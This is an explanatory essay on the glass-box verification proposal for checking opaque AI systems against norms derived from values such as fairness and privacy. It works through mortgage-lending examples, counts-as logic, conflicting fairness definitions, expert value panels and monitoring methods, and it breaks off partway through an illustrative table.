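# Glass-box verification: checking opaque AI systems against norms derived from stated values

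## What is the glass-box proposal, and what problem does it answer?

Glass-box verification is a method for checking an AI system against stated values, such as fairness or privacy, without examining how the system works inside. Evaluators first turn each value into written rules about the information that goes into the system and the decisions that come out. They then check the system's actual inputs and outputs against those rules. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method for systems that affect people directly, in areas such as consumer finance and criminal justice. The "glass box" is the set of explicit rules around a system that may itself remain opaque.

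Suppose a bank uses an AI system, trained on years of past decisions, to approve or refuse mortgages. The system uses each applicant's income, savings and house price, but neither the loan officer nor the engineers can trace why it refused one applicant and approved her neighbour. The bank has promised to lend fairly, but the applicant, the bank's managers and regulators can't tell whether it does by inspecting the system. The promise is little help, because the bank has never spelled out what fair lending would look like.

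The bank's lending system is an *opaque system*, or black box: people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot access or cannot understand its internal workings. Fairness is a *value*, an abstract ideal that the system should respect. A *norm* is a rule for what must be done to respect a value in a given context, meaning a particular legal or social setting or the viewpoint of a particular group. A *requirement* is the most concrete kind of norm, and it mentions only inputs and outputs so that someone can check it. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), the conference version of the paper, illustrates these levels with the value of privacy. After discussion with the people concerned, the bank might adopt the norm that customers need to reveal only the personal information that the tax agency already holds. The requirement is then that no other personal data enters the system, and a clerk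 who can see the inputs can check this without knowing what the system does with them.

The 2019 paper also uses the word *audit* repeatedly without defining it. An audit ordinarily examines how an organisation or system behaves against criteria the auditor knows beforehand, and it ends in a finding that others can act on. The word "fairness" alone does not give an auditor such criteria.

### Why a system may stay opaque

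The usual demand in such cases is for transparency, which Aler Tubella and colleagues take to mean that the factors influencing a decision should be visible to the people who use, regulate or are affected by the system. They don't object to this goal, but they give three reasons why it may be impossible or undesirable to reach. The technical reason is that an algorithm may be hard to explain. The economic reason is cost, including the loss of trade secrets. The social reason is that revealing the inputs may violate the privacy people expect.

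A résumé screener that Amazon built and later scrapped illustrates the technical reason. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, and it came to penalise applications that referred to women's colleges or women's sports (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*). The bias emerged from many weak signals in combination, not from a single rule that a reader could have found and removed, so overseers had to look for it in the system's behaviour.

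Trade secrets and privacy are weaker grounds. They are reasons for a bank not to publish its model, but they need not stop it from showing the model to a regulator in confidence, and a bank can keep a very simple scoring formula just as secret as a neural network. The Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon makes the related point that many systems notorious for bias were not technical black boxes. One could therefore object that a method designed to work without inside access is too lenient on owners, since it accommodates secrecy that a regulator ought perhaps to challenge. The 2019 paper's practical answer is that those who check a system do not always have access to its internals or design, and the method should still work for them. That is a good reason to have such a method, but not to turn down inside access where an owner could grant it.

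Access to an algorithm's workings would not ensure fairness either. *On Bias, Black-Boxes and the Quest for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post from Delft Design for Values, the Dutch institute where part of the glass-box idea originated, argues that learning algorithms pick up people's prejudices along with other regularities in the data people produce. Opening the box may give a better idea of what the algorithm does, but the algorithm will go on enforcing the biased patterns. The post instead recommends openness about everything around the algorithm, such as where the data came from, who made the design choices and who pays. Aler Tubella and colleagues also want designers to document their choices, and they add a check on what the finished system does.

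### The argument from human institutions

Opaque decisions are much older than AI. A loan officer may be unable to say exactly why one applicant seemed reliable, and outsiders can rarely reconstruct how a company's board reached a decision. Societies manage such decisions through audits, contracts and monitoring, which Aler Tubella and colleagues argue also make it possible to hold someone accountable when a decision goes wrong. They propose treating AI systems the same way. A bank can give its software written lending rules and review its decisions, much as it would with a new employee. *Governance by Glass-box*, a shorter workshop version of the paper by Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, says that transparency need only provide enough information for safe use and human accountability, not complete comprehension.

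The longer paper begins with the history of the automatic elevator. Engineers had fully developed it by 1900, but most people were too uneasy to ride in one. Attitudes changed only after a strike paralysed New York in 1945 and the industry ran a large publicity campaign in the early 1950s. Over the same period, the American standards body updated its elevator safety code to set minimum requirements. Passengers did not need to understand the machinery, which fits the paper's argument. But much of the change in attitude came from the strike and the publicity campaign, so the episode is better evidence of how people come to trust a machine than of whether that trust is justified.

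The comparison with institutions shows that people routinely govern decisions they cannot see into, but it does not show that the same methods work as well on software. An auditor can question a loan officer about a strange case. The officer also brings common sense to situations the rulebook does not cover, and the prospect of losing her job influences her between audits. A statistical model offers none of this by itself, so any accountability has to fall on the people who build, buy and run it. The 2019 paper recognises this and warns that, without legal routes for assigning responsibility to owners and users, tools of this kind could end up with the problem of privately owned militias, for whose actions nobody effectively answers.

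### The proposal in outline

The bank's system is opaque, and its promise is also vague. By 2019 the United Nations, the European Union and several professional bodies had published statements of principle for AI or were preparing them. Aler Tubella and colleagues complain that such statements often don't specify precisely how to interpret a value in a concrete application. Their example is a recruitment system meant to be fair. Fairness could mean equal access to resources or equal opportunities, and designers would build different systems depending on which meaning they chose.

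The method addresses both halves of the problem in two stages. In the *interpretation stage*, the people responsible for the system and other stakeholders translate each value into norms for a given context, then those norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. They record every step in statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the *observation stage*, someone checks the system's behaviour against the requirements. The checker may try to prove mathematically that the system cannot break them (formal verification), run the system on simulated cases, or monitor its decisions in use. If the inputs and outputs meet the requirements, the system counts as adhering to the value in that context. If they do not, the record from the interpretation stage shows which norm, and so which value, the broken requirement came from.

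Because the requirements don't refer to a system's internal workings, a regulator can apply the same ones to a neural network and to a program with hand-written rules, and compare the results. The regulator can also check one system against two interpretations of the same value, for instance where American and European rules on handling data differ. Once the bank has published what it means by "fair", customers can decide how much to trust its use of the word.

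Aler Tubella and colleagues accurately call their account a "sketch". They work through a mortgage case on paper but report no running implementation or experiment. They leave it to later research to develop a formal language for the requirements, link that language to formal verification, and build a glass box. They are also inconsistent about what a successful check shows. In the abstract, they claim that staying inside the box is enough to "guarantee" that the system adheres to the value, but in the body of the paper they say that checking the requirements only approximates compliance with it. The more cautious claim is better, because a requirement captures only as much of fairness as its drafters managed to write into it.

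### Where the idea came from

All four authors, Andrea Aler Tubella, Andreas Theodorou, Frank Dignum and Virginia Dignum, gave Umeå University in northern Sweden as their affiliation. The group was new. Umeå University's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018) reports that Virginia Dignum was among the first professors recruited by the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, a large Swedish research programme. The programme and a European Union grant both helped fund the glass-box work. Theodorou's earlier research took a different approach to transparency, exposing a system's internal workings. His doctoral thesis at Bath, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, describes tools he built to display in real time how a robot selects its actions.

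The proposal combines two older lines of Dutch research. One is Design for Values, an engineering approach in which designers identify the relevant values at the start and link them to formal requirements as the work proceeds. Virginia Dignum was executive director of Delft's Design for Values institute before she moved to Sweden, according to TU Delft's *Dr. M. V. Dignum*. The other is research on norms for software agents, which are programs that act on behalf of people or organisations. Frank Dignum, who is still affiliated with Utrecht according to Umeå University's *Frank Dignum*, worked on this for years with colleagues in Utrecht and Barcelona.

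*From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2007) describes the central difficulty with electronic institutions, computer environments in which software agents deal with one another under common rules. Lawmakers keep human norms abstract on purpose, so that they apply for a long time and in many circumstances. An electronic institution cannot run on such norms until someone has connected them to concrete operations. The interpretation stage of the glass-box method makes the same kind of connection, but starts from values such as "be fair" and "respect privacy" instead of regulations.

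The proposal appeared in several forms within a few months. Its authors posted it on arXiv, an open archive of research papers, in April 2019. In June they took the four-page version to the annual workshop of the Swedish Artificial Intelligence Society (SAIS) in Umeå, where SAIS's *Program* (2019) lists it as a poster under "Ongoing Works". That version leaves out the worked mortgage case and has the running head "Glass is the new Black". The full paper then appeared in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main conferences, in a special track on human well-being. Aler Tubella and Virginia Dignum also had a companion paper at a safety workshop held alongside that conference in Macao on 11 and 12 August. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it in *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* as *The Glass Box Approach: Verifying Contextual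 Adherence to Values*.

### Other meanings of "glass box"

The name can be confusing because most people who write about glass-box AI mean a system they can see into. Rystrøm and colleagues use the term only for systems that learn their decision rules from data but whose logic experts can still inspect. Their example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and an auditor can look up how much each variable adds to the score. A deep neural network can never be a glass box by this definition, but the 2019 method puts a glass box around the system and is meant for opaque systems of this kind. Readable models are a competing way to give people grounds for trust.

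*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) uses the word for something in between: a layer of probabilistic reasoning that experts specify and that others can examine, challenge and correct, in contrast to the bare output of a language model. The paper also warns that structured, auditable records may carry more authority within an institution than raw output does, so a mistake by the people who specified the structure becomes more serious. This applies to the 2019 method too, because a neat list of norms with a tick beside each could carry the same added authority with a bank's managers.

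Software engineers use "glass box" in a third, older sense. In glass-box testing, also called white-box testing, the tester reads the source code and chooses test cases that exercise particular parts of it. In black-box testing, the tester works from a specification of what the program should do and ignores the code. Aler Tubella and colleagues do what software engineers would call black-box testing when they run a system on trial cases and compare the results with their requirements.

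## How does a value become a norm that can be checked, and who decides?

The norms that a bank and its stakeholders write in the interpretation stage should be complete enough that meeting them counts as respecting the value. This is hard because each step from value to requirement makes the rule easier to check but loses some of the value's meaning.

### From value to requirement

The bank's privacy norm lets customers withhold any personal information that the tax agency does not already have, but the requirement covers only information entered into the software. A loan officer who asks an applicant about her marriage but does not enter her answer breaks the norm without violating the requirement.

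In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella and colleagues link these levels in both directions. In the downward direction, a more concrete rule *counts as* a more abstract one in some context. In the upward direction, people follow a requirement *for the sake of* a norm, and the norm for the sake of a value. They take this second relation from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. The two relations differ. A bank might delete old applications for the sake of privacy, yet few people would accept that deletion alone counts as respecting privacy.

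The upward link records the reasons for a design choice. An engineer who finds a filter on the input data can trace it to the norm about tax data and from there to privacy, so she knows which value removing it could affect. Aler Tubella and colleagues compare this with regulated software industries, where developers seeking accreditation under ISO 9001, a quality management standard, already map new features and bug reports to code changes. The links are rarely one to one, since almost any action affects several values, some for better and some for worse.

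Drafters also need a language for stating norms and connecting them to values. Logicians often write norms in deontic languages, which express obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In such a language, the bank can state that nobody may enter health records into the system. But an auditor who finds no health records in the input log also needs a statement that obeying this rule "counts as" respecting privacy.

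### The logic of "counts as"

The form "X counts as Y in context C" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for constitutive rules, which create the thing they are about. The rules of chess create checkmate, for example, whereas a speed limit only regulates driving, which people could do without it. In the mid-1990s Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalized the form in logic, in work on how institutions give some people the power to create facts, as when a registrar's declaration makes two people married.

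The logician Davide Grossi illustrates "counts as" rules with a fictional tribe, the Noîsulli, in which eating the chief's food counts as being "tû-tû". The word has no meaning outside the tribe's rules, so the tribe as a whole can't be wrong about what makes someone tû-tû. Fairness is different, because a rejected applicant can still object that a lending rule is unfair after a bank and its stakeholders have agreed to count it as fair. Aler Tubella and colleagues liken interpretation decisions to Searle's constitutive rules, which take this "counts as" form, because the decisions define the system that engineers then build. The comparison works for the bank's software and records, but agreement at the bank can't make an unfair rule fair.

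*Modal logic investigations in the semantics of counts-as*, by Grossi, Meyer and Frank Dignum (one of the four people behind the glass-box proposal), treats a counts-as statement as a classification that holds only relative to a context. Each possible situation makes every basic statement either true or false. A context is a set of these situations, and a statement holds in the context if it is true in all of them. "X counts as Y in C" then means that Y is true in every situation in C where X is true. If X, Y and C also stand for the corresponding sets of situations, the condition is C ∩ X ⊆ Y.

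A checker can chain two classifications made in the same context, C. If meeting a requirement counts as meeting a norm in C, and meeting the norm counts as respecting a value in C, then meeting the requirement counts as respecting the value in C. This lets a checker use a data log to judge whether a system respects privacy. The inference fails if the two classifications belong to different contexts. For example, a bank can't combine its regulator's view of which data satisfies a norm with its customers' view of what the norm achieves, and then claim that its system passes by both their standards.

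Computers also handle classification well. Grossi and his colleagues worked out counts-as in modal logic, the logic of what holds across a range of situations. Grossi, Frank Dignum, Huib Aldewereld and Javier Vázquez-Salceda also used description logic, a family of formal languages for reasoning about categories. By 2010 Aldewereld and others were proposing counts-as statements to formalise interpretations of abstract norms so that programmers could implement them.

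*The many faces of counts-as* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2008) separates three readings of "X counts as Y". The weakest is that X falls under Y in a given context, and the strongest is that a rule of the context makes X into Y. If a bank's list of norms uses the weak reading, the bank is making a claim about existing rules and could be mistaken, whereas if it uses the strong reading, the bank is setting a rule, and one can ask what gave it the right to do so.

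### One requirement in two contexts

*The Glass Box Approach* (Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2019) formalizes the method using the counts-as relation. Observations of the system determine which of a set of basic statements are true. A checker can use those results to compute which norms the system has met, then move up the hierarchy to find which values the system respects in each context.

A small invented case shows the procedure at work. Suppose the bank's system takes in each applicant's income, savings, debts and church membership. In some countries the tax agency records church membership because it collects a church tax. Two basic statements matter here:

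- T: the tax agency already holds every personal item that entered the system.
- R: every personal item that entered the system bears on the applicant's ability to repay.

The input log makes T true and R false.

One context is an agreement between the bank and its customers. Under it, T counts as revealing no more than the state already knows, which in turn counts as respecting privacy, so the bank passes. The other context is a stricter professional code, under which R counts as respecting privacy but T does not. The code's drafters were thinking of situations where all the data came from tax records and the bank was still prying. The same log therefore supports the verdict "respects privacy" under the agreement but not under the code.

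This does not mean that the bank violated the code, because a counts-as rule applies in only one direction. Satisfying R is enough to respect privacy, but there might be other ways to respect it. To report a violation, the drafters need a further rule, such as "entering an item unrelated to repayment counts as violating privacy". If the bank's list contains only rules of the first kind, the bank can fail to earn a pass but can never be found in violation, so a reader of the audit needs to know which kind of rule the drafters wrote.

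Under the classification reading, a pass also survives facts that ought to overturn it. If T is enough for privacy under the customers' agreement, then T together with any other fact is enough too. If the rule is taken literally, the bank would still pass after publishing everyone's church membership on its website. A drafter who thinks of this problem can repair the rule by adding a condition on where the data goes, but the repair depends on someone thinking of it.

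### The mortgage norms

Fairness is harder to translate into norms than privacy because a mortgage decision affects people in different positions. Aler Tubella and colleagues start from the general idea that a fair arrangement divides costs and benefits in a way all stakeholders can accept, and they find at least three perspectives on it. The decision should be fair between the bank and the customer, so that the bank avoids a high risk of losing its money and a customer who can afford a mortgage gets one. It should be fair between one customer and another. It should also remain fair over time, so the bank should not change its policy drastically from one day to the next without warning.

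Two of their example norms concern the bank and the customer. One requires the bank to grant a mortgage if the loan is less than 70 per cent of the property's execution value, roughly the price it would fetch in a forced sale. If the customer stops paying, the bank can sell the house, deduct its costs and still recover its money. The other requires the bank to grant the mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30 per cent of the customer's expected income. This norm only limits when the bank may refuse, so the bank may still lend to someone whose payments exceed 30 per cent, for instance because her income is so high that plenty is left over.

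The first norm protects the bank's money and the second protects the customer's budget, so it matters how the bank combines them. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $200,000 against a house with an execution value of $300,000, about 67 per cent of that value, and her payments would take 45 per cent of her income. If meeting either norm is enough, the bank must lend to her, and it will get its money back even if she loses her home. If she has to meet both, the bank may refuse. The formal hierarchy represents these two options as "or" and "and", and choosing between them is part of how the bank interprets fairness.

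Between customers, the example norm is that people in the same five-year age bracket, whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that the criteria for similarity can introduce bias. If the bank looks at expected income over the next ten years instead of the next year, it favours people with permanent jobs over temporary staff, who can't guarantee an income beyond about two years.

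Read strictly, the norm on similar customers also conflicts with the 30 per cent norm. Suppose applicants in one age bracket all want the same loan, with payments of $1,000 a month. Someone who earns $3,400 a month would spend just over 29 per cent of it on the loan, so the bank must approve her. Someone who earns $3,300 would spend slightly more than 30 per cent, so the 30 per cent norm doesn't require the bank to approve him, but he is similar to her and must get the same decision. An applicant who earns $3,200 is similar to him, and if there is an applicant at every $100 step, the bank must eventually approve people who would spend most of their income on the loan. Any fixed cut-off on income creates this problem, because it separates two people who are almost alike. The exact figures are only illustrations, and Aler Tubella and colleagues don't defend them, but a bank that adopted both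 norms would have to specify which one takes priority.

The norm about tax data balances fairness against privacy: customers give the bank everything they give the tax agency and nothing more. In the example, a couple qualify for a loan but are expecting a child and plan to work part-time after the birth, which could cut their income to 75 per cent of its present level. Loan payments that took 28 per cent of their income before would then take about 37 per cent. One can argue that the couple should tell the bank, but also that their plans are private and that a lot may happen before the baby arrives. The norm gives the bank reliable financial information and lets the couple keep their plans to themselves.

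This norm also restricts the fairness norms, because tax records mostly describe past income and the 30 per cent norm refers to expected income. A bank that enters only tax data has to estimate future income from it, and may be unable to tell a permanent employee from one whose contract ends next year. Aler Tubella and colleagues present the norm as a possible compromise, open to debate. They suggest that customers who find it too intrusive might go to another bank that asks for less data and therefore lends more cautiously.

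### When the choice of norm decides the outcome

The logic does not determine which norms to use, so a critic can object that the drafters settle the outcome when they choose a norm, and that the later checking only confirms their choice. For example, Aler Tubella and colleagues list two well-known definitions of fairness, demographic parity and equal odds, as ways to make "equal opportunities" precise. Under demographic parity, a lender approves the same share of applicants in each group. Under equal odds, the groups have the same rate of mistaken refusals among applicants who can repay, and the same rate of mistaken approvals among those who cannot. A bank that has chosen equal opportunities over equal access to resources still has to choose between these two definitions.

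Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 can repay in group A and 40 in group B. The table compares three lenders, and each cell gives the figure for group A first.

| Lender | Approved | Can repay but refused | Cannot repay but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts repayment perfectly | 60 and 40 | 0 of 60 and 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 and 0 of 60 |
| Approves the 50 best risks in each group | 50 and 50 | 10 of 60 and 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 and 10 of 60 |
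| Makes mistakes at equal rates | 62 and 48 | 6 of 60 and 4 of 40 | 8 of 40 and 12 of 60 |

The perfect lender satisfies equal odds because it makes no mistakes in either group, but it approves 60 per cent of group A and only 40 per cent of group B. The lender with equal approvals has to turn away ten people in group A who could repay and lend to ten people in group B who can't. The last, more realistic lender approves 90 per cent of those who can repay and 20 per cent of those who can't in both groups, so it approves 62 per cent of group A and 48 per cent of group B.

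Better prediction does not remove the conflict. Suppose a lender approves a share *r* of the people who can repay and a share *w* of the people who can't. Equal odds requires *r* and *w* to be the same in both groups, so the lender approves 60*r* + 40*w* people in group A and 40*r* + 60*w* in group B. The difference is 20(*r* − *w*), which is zero only if *r* equals *w*. Such a lender approves people who can't repay as readily as people who can, which is no better than a lottery. As long as the groups differ in how many people can repay, any lender that does better than a lottery must break at least one of the two norms.

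Fewer people in group B may be able to repay (40 rather than 60) because employers have paid them less, or because earlier lenders charged them more. Someone who thinks a bank should help correct this will lean towards equal approvals, while someone who worries about lending people money they can't repay will lean towards equal odds. Equal approvals are also easier to check, though that is a poor reason for choosing them as the norm. An auditor can count approvals directly but has to estimate the error rates, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

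Aler Tubella and colleagues reply that their method ties whichever norm people choose to a stated view of fairness, so that others can see the choice and dispute it. They do not claim that the method finds the right norm. I think their answer is fair but limited.

Every lender follows some policy whether or not anyone writes it down, and a bank that trains a model to predict repayment has probably given up on approving both groups equally without discussing it. Once the bank writes its choice down, an applicant from group B can see it and demand a justification, but she has no power to change it. Going to another bank helps only if other banks publish different norms, and people can't choose a different court or welfare office.

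Aler Tubella and colleagues want all stakeholders to take part in the interpretation stage, and they want a record of how the organisers elicited the values and whom they included. They accept that the personal views and cultural background of the people who decide will influence the result. They do not specify who counts as a stakeholder or what happens when stakeholders disagree.

### Asking a panel of experts

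Verdiesen (2024) tried eliciting the values through organised discussion. Her doctoral thesis at Delft, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Virginia Dignum co-supervised, applies the glass-box method to military drones. She used the Value Deliberation Process, which Pigmans had designed to help people understand one another's positions by discussing values instead of solutions. Participants list an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and rank the options. They then discuss which values each option promotes or threatens, and rank the options again.

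Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, and 14 took part in two online sessions. Two completed a questionnaire at the wrong point, which left 12 usable sets of answers. The participants read about an armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear explosives from a road. The drone detects movement behind a rock, and the participants had to rank five possible responses and a sixth option stating that none of the five was acceptable.

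In the first ranking, the panels preferred a drone that only warns the soldiers, followed by two options in which it asks permission to attack, two in which it attacks automatically, and finally "none is acceptable". After the discussion, only the two automatic options changed places. The one that moved ahead has the drone attack after it recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and uses facial recognition to identify the people behind the rock, with 99 per cent confidence, as members of an opposing group. In the other, the drone attacks after recognising the weapons alone.

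Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes which options people find acceptable, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 12 people ranked the options, and no comparison group ranked them twice without a discussion in between. Most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. The part of the ranking that did not change is more informative. Both before and after the discussion, the panels placed every option that left the decision to attack with a human above every option that did not. Verdiesen also asked four outside experts to comment on the results, and the two who replied said they could use the findings in their work.

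The participants marked reliability as a relevant value, but in discussion they disagreed about what the 99 per cent figure meant for it. Military staff who were not experts in computer vision thought it made the system more reliable. A computer-vision expert thought that 99 per cent was too uncertain and no improvement. To write a norm for reliability, the panels would have had to agree on a threshold, which their agreement on the value did not give them.

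The panels produced a list of relevant values, and Verdiesen left deriving norms and requirements from them as a next step. When she later simulated a surveillance drone, she took its norms from existing military rules. The panels therefore tested the start of the interpretation stage but not the translation of values into norms that the glass-box method depends on.

The design of the exercise also influenced the list. Participants chose from 16 values that Verdiesen had drawn up from earlier research and a pilot study. Afterwards they named several that were missing, including distinction, necessity and precaution, all familiar principles in the law of armed conflict. A summary like this can also easily leave out a single participant's objection. One participant felt very uncomfortable with the image recognition and raised privacy, which is not among the eight values that the panels highlighted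 as relevant.

The 12 participants came from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy, industry and, in one case, a non-governmental organisation. None of these categories covers people who live where such drones fly. Verdiesen decided against further sessions with lay people because she thought they would add no qualitative data. That is doubtful, since the exercise was about values and technical knowledge doesn't settle how much risk a bystander should bear. Lay people can also use the process, which Pigmans and colleagues tested at a large citizens' summit in Rotterdam in 2017.

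### Writing the norms once for many systems

Panels take time, and a second panel might produce different norms for the same kind of system. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, 2022) identifies this as a limit of the glass-box method, which Theodorou and Virginia Dignum had earlier helped propose. The paper argues that each application needs a separate interpretation, which demands considerable expertise and may give diverse results. It adds that the method covers only technical compliance because it concentrates on measurable requirements, although an AI system's effects also depend on the people and organisations around it.

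In the Responsible Norms (RAIN) framework, experts break a policy document down into a graph of norms that other people can reuse. Each norm links a value, a stakeholder and a feature of the system or its use, and describes how the feature threatens the value for that stakeholder. For instance, the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI include data governance under privacy. The use of personal data threatens data governance for end users, so the graph includes a norm that connects the three.

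To build the graph, the experts first go through the policy issue by issue and extract the norms it contains. They then consider every combination of a value, a stakeholder and a feature, and ask whether it involves a threat that the policy doesn't mention. Ten of each would give a thousand combinations, which helps to explain why Brännström and colleagues want organisations to share the result.

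To assess a particular system, someone records which features it has, and only the norms for those features apply. Some requirements can be tested automatically or monitored continually. Others are questions about documents, design choices or the organisation, which a person has to answer. These questions extend the glass-box method beyond inputs and outputs, but they also make it rely again on what owners report about themselves.

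Brännström and colleagues illustrate the framework with a public body that is considering a voice-controlled home system for elderly care. The system processes recordings of vulnerable users remotely to collect marketing data. It scores well on national safety standards but badly on privacy, and the buyer rejects it. The developer could then switch to processing recordings on site, which is an ordinary engineering and business problem. They left field tests to future work and give no evidence that two assessors using the same graph would reach the same verdict.

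Their scoring rule gives each category the worst score of any norm within it, so a company can't make up for a serious failure by doing well on something less relevant, as it could with an average. The rule becomes awkward when definitions of a value conflict. A RAIN graph can contain policies that define fairness differently, because the experts split each definition into its own component values. Suppose one policy requires equal approvals and another requires equal odds. With the two groups of applicants described earlier, any lender that does better than a lottery will fail at least one policy. If the assessor puts both policies in one fairness category, every such lender gets a bad score. If the assessor reports them separately, as a RAIN graph allows, the buyer learns which definition the lender fails but still has to decide which one matters.

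Theodorou has since approached such conflicts differently in *CAVA*, a paper he co-wrote with McKinlay, Hoffmann and others. It proposes a method of contextual argumentation for autonomous agents when several strategies are valid and values may conflict. The method concerns how an agent should reason about its decisions, whereas a bank's managers have to choose a norm before anyone can check their system against it.

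Under RAIN, policymakers write the definitions, experts judge which features threaten which values, and the buyer selects the policies that count. This helps a small organisation with no ethics specialist, because it can use norms it could not have written. But the organisation also depends on the experts' judgements. If the experts overlooked a threat when they built the graph, everyone who relies on the graph will overlook it too.

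## How is a system checked from its inputs and outputs alone?

In the observation stage, a checker compares the lending system's behaviour with the bank's list of requirements. *Governance by Glass-Box* names formal verification, simulation and monitoring as ways to do this but doesn't describe any of them in detail. The three methods differ in how much access the checker needs and in which decisions the result covers.

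### Proofs, trial cases and live decisions

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every possible input. For example, a verifier might try to prove that the bank's system never refuses an applicant whose payments would take less than 30 per cent of her income. Of the three methods, only this one covers future applicants. But the proof requires a description of the system, such as the weights of a neural network, so the verifier usually needs the access to the system's internals that the glass-box method tries to do without.

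Proofs also become impractical as systems grow. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools for proving that a network treats similar inputs alike usually fail on networks with more than 1,000 neurons. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) finds that proofs of fairness are often infeasible for realistic systems, which may contain complex learned components and accept a huge range of inputs.

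A bank can sometimes prove that its system meets a norm without opening the model, by placing a small program in front of it. For example, the program might approve every application with payments under 30 per cent of income and pass the rest to the model. Anyone can then confirm by reading the program that the combined system meets the 30 per cent norm, whatever the model does. *Monitoring norms* (2018), a survey of the field by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, describes a related device called an enforcement monitor, which rewrites a system's behaviour when it deviates from the rules. This approach works well when the rule determines the right answer, but less well for "treat similar applicants alike", because the program would have to know which of two conflicting decisions to change.

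In a simulation, the checker runs the system on invented or past applications and compares the results with the requirements. She needs permission to submit trial cases but doesn't need to see inside the system. She chooses the cases, so she can submit an application, lower the income by $100 and submit it again. Two real applicants who differ only in that way might never approach the same bank. However, she can't try every combination, because ten pieces of information with ten possible values each already give ten billion.

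Dastani and colleagues explain that software engineers monitor running programs when they can't get the code, or when analysing it in advance would take too much computation. Both reasons can apply to the bank's system. A monitor needs only the applications and decisions, but it covers only people who actually apply. It also reports a wrongful refusal only after the applicant has received it, unless the bank holds each decision back until the monitor has finished.

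### What makes a norm enforceable

Aler Tubella and colleagues take two conditions for an enforceable norm from a 2007 paper by Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues on regulating software agents. A machine must be able to verify the norm with the time and resources available, and the check must take little enough time and computation to run at any moment. "Treat applicants with respect" fails the first condition, because no program can compute respect from a log of mortgage decisions.

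The 30 per cent norm meets both conditions, since a program only has to divide the monthly payment by the monthly income and look at the decision. But the drafters must first choose a figure for expected income, which could be the income on the applicant's last tax return. If they use the bank's own forecast instead, the bank can pass the check by forecasting low incomes for people it wants to refuse.

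These conditions concern how easily someone can check a norm, and a norm that is hard to check may still be easy to build into a system. *Governance by Glass-Box* gives the example of a norm that decisions should not deviate by more than a certain percentage from those in similar cases. A bank can work towards this by training a neural network on all its decisions from recent years, because the network will tend to repeat their patterns. But to monitor the norm, someone has to define similarity, find every past case that resembles the new one and compare the outcomes. A bank with 100,000 past decisions has about five billion pairs to consider. It still has to do this after building the norm in, because training makes consistent decisions likely but doesn't guarantee them.

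Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that whoever governs the system should specify levels of quality. A minimum level of fairness might guarantee a mortgage to everyone below a 30 per cent threshold, and a more refined level might also require the same treatment for all similar applicants. A checker can test the minimum level on one application at a time, but needs data about many applicants from a particular period and region to test the refined level.

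The result depends on the period over which the monitor compares decisions. Suppose the bank announces stricter lending rules and introduces them in March. In April it may refuse an applicant who closely resembles one it approved in February. If the monitor compares decisions across the whole year, it will report unequal treatment after every policy change. If it compares decisions within a single week, it may find few similar applicants to compare.

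### How tightly to draw the box

A norm can be cheap to check and still fit the system badly. Aler Tubella and colleagues discuss two ways of tying mortgage rates to the central bank's interest rate, one that multiplies the central bank's rate by 1.5 and one that adds 2 percentage points to it. If the bank treats both as caps, they give these limits:

| Central bank rate | Cap at 1.5 times the rate | Cap at the rate plus 2 points |
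|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 8% | 12% | 10% |

When the central bank's rate is 4 per cent, the two caps are identical, so drafters who thought only about ordinary conditions would see no reason to prefer one. When the rate falls to zero, the first cap requires the bank to lend without interest. The bank will then either stop lending or break the norm, and neither outcome is much evidence of whether it treats its customers fairly.

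The second cap still works when the central bank's rate is zero, but Aler Tubella and colleagues worry that it might be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Such a cap limits only the highest rate a customer can pay. With the central bank's rate at 4 per cent, the bank could charge one customer 4.5 per cent and her almost identical neighbour 6 per cent without exceeding either cap. On a loan of $200,000, the neighbour would pay about $3,000 more in interest in the first year.

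A crude box can rule out acceptable behaviour, while a very specific one can stop the system from adapting. If the bank wrote a formula that fixed the rate for every possible customer, the AI system would have nothing left to decide. To limit the gap between the two neighbours while leaving the system some freedom, the bank needs a norm that compares customers with each other.

### Norms that compare decisions

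A checker can apply an interest cap or the 30 per cent norm to one decision at a time. But "similar applicants get the same decision" is a relational norm, so the checker has to compare decisions to find a violation. Researchers in runtime verification, the field that checks programs as they run, call such requirements *hyperproperties*, a term from the computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider. An ordinary property defines which runs of a program are acceptable, whereas a hyperproperty defines which sets of runs are acceptable, because runs that look fine individually can be unacceptable together.

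Security researchers need this idea to define a leak. To find out whether a program reveals a password, they compare runs with different passwords and see whether the visible output changes. An auditor who suspects that a lender takes ethnicity into account has a similar problem.

A comparison between two applicants concerns a hyperproperty if each application counts as a separate run, but an ordinary property if the bank's whole log counts as one long run. Either way, the checker needs some information about earlier decisions to judge the latest one.

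An invented log shows the difference. Three applicants in the same age bracket want the same loan, with payments of $900 a month.

| Monthly income | Share of income | What the 30 per cent norm requires |
|---|---|---|
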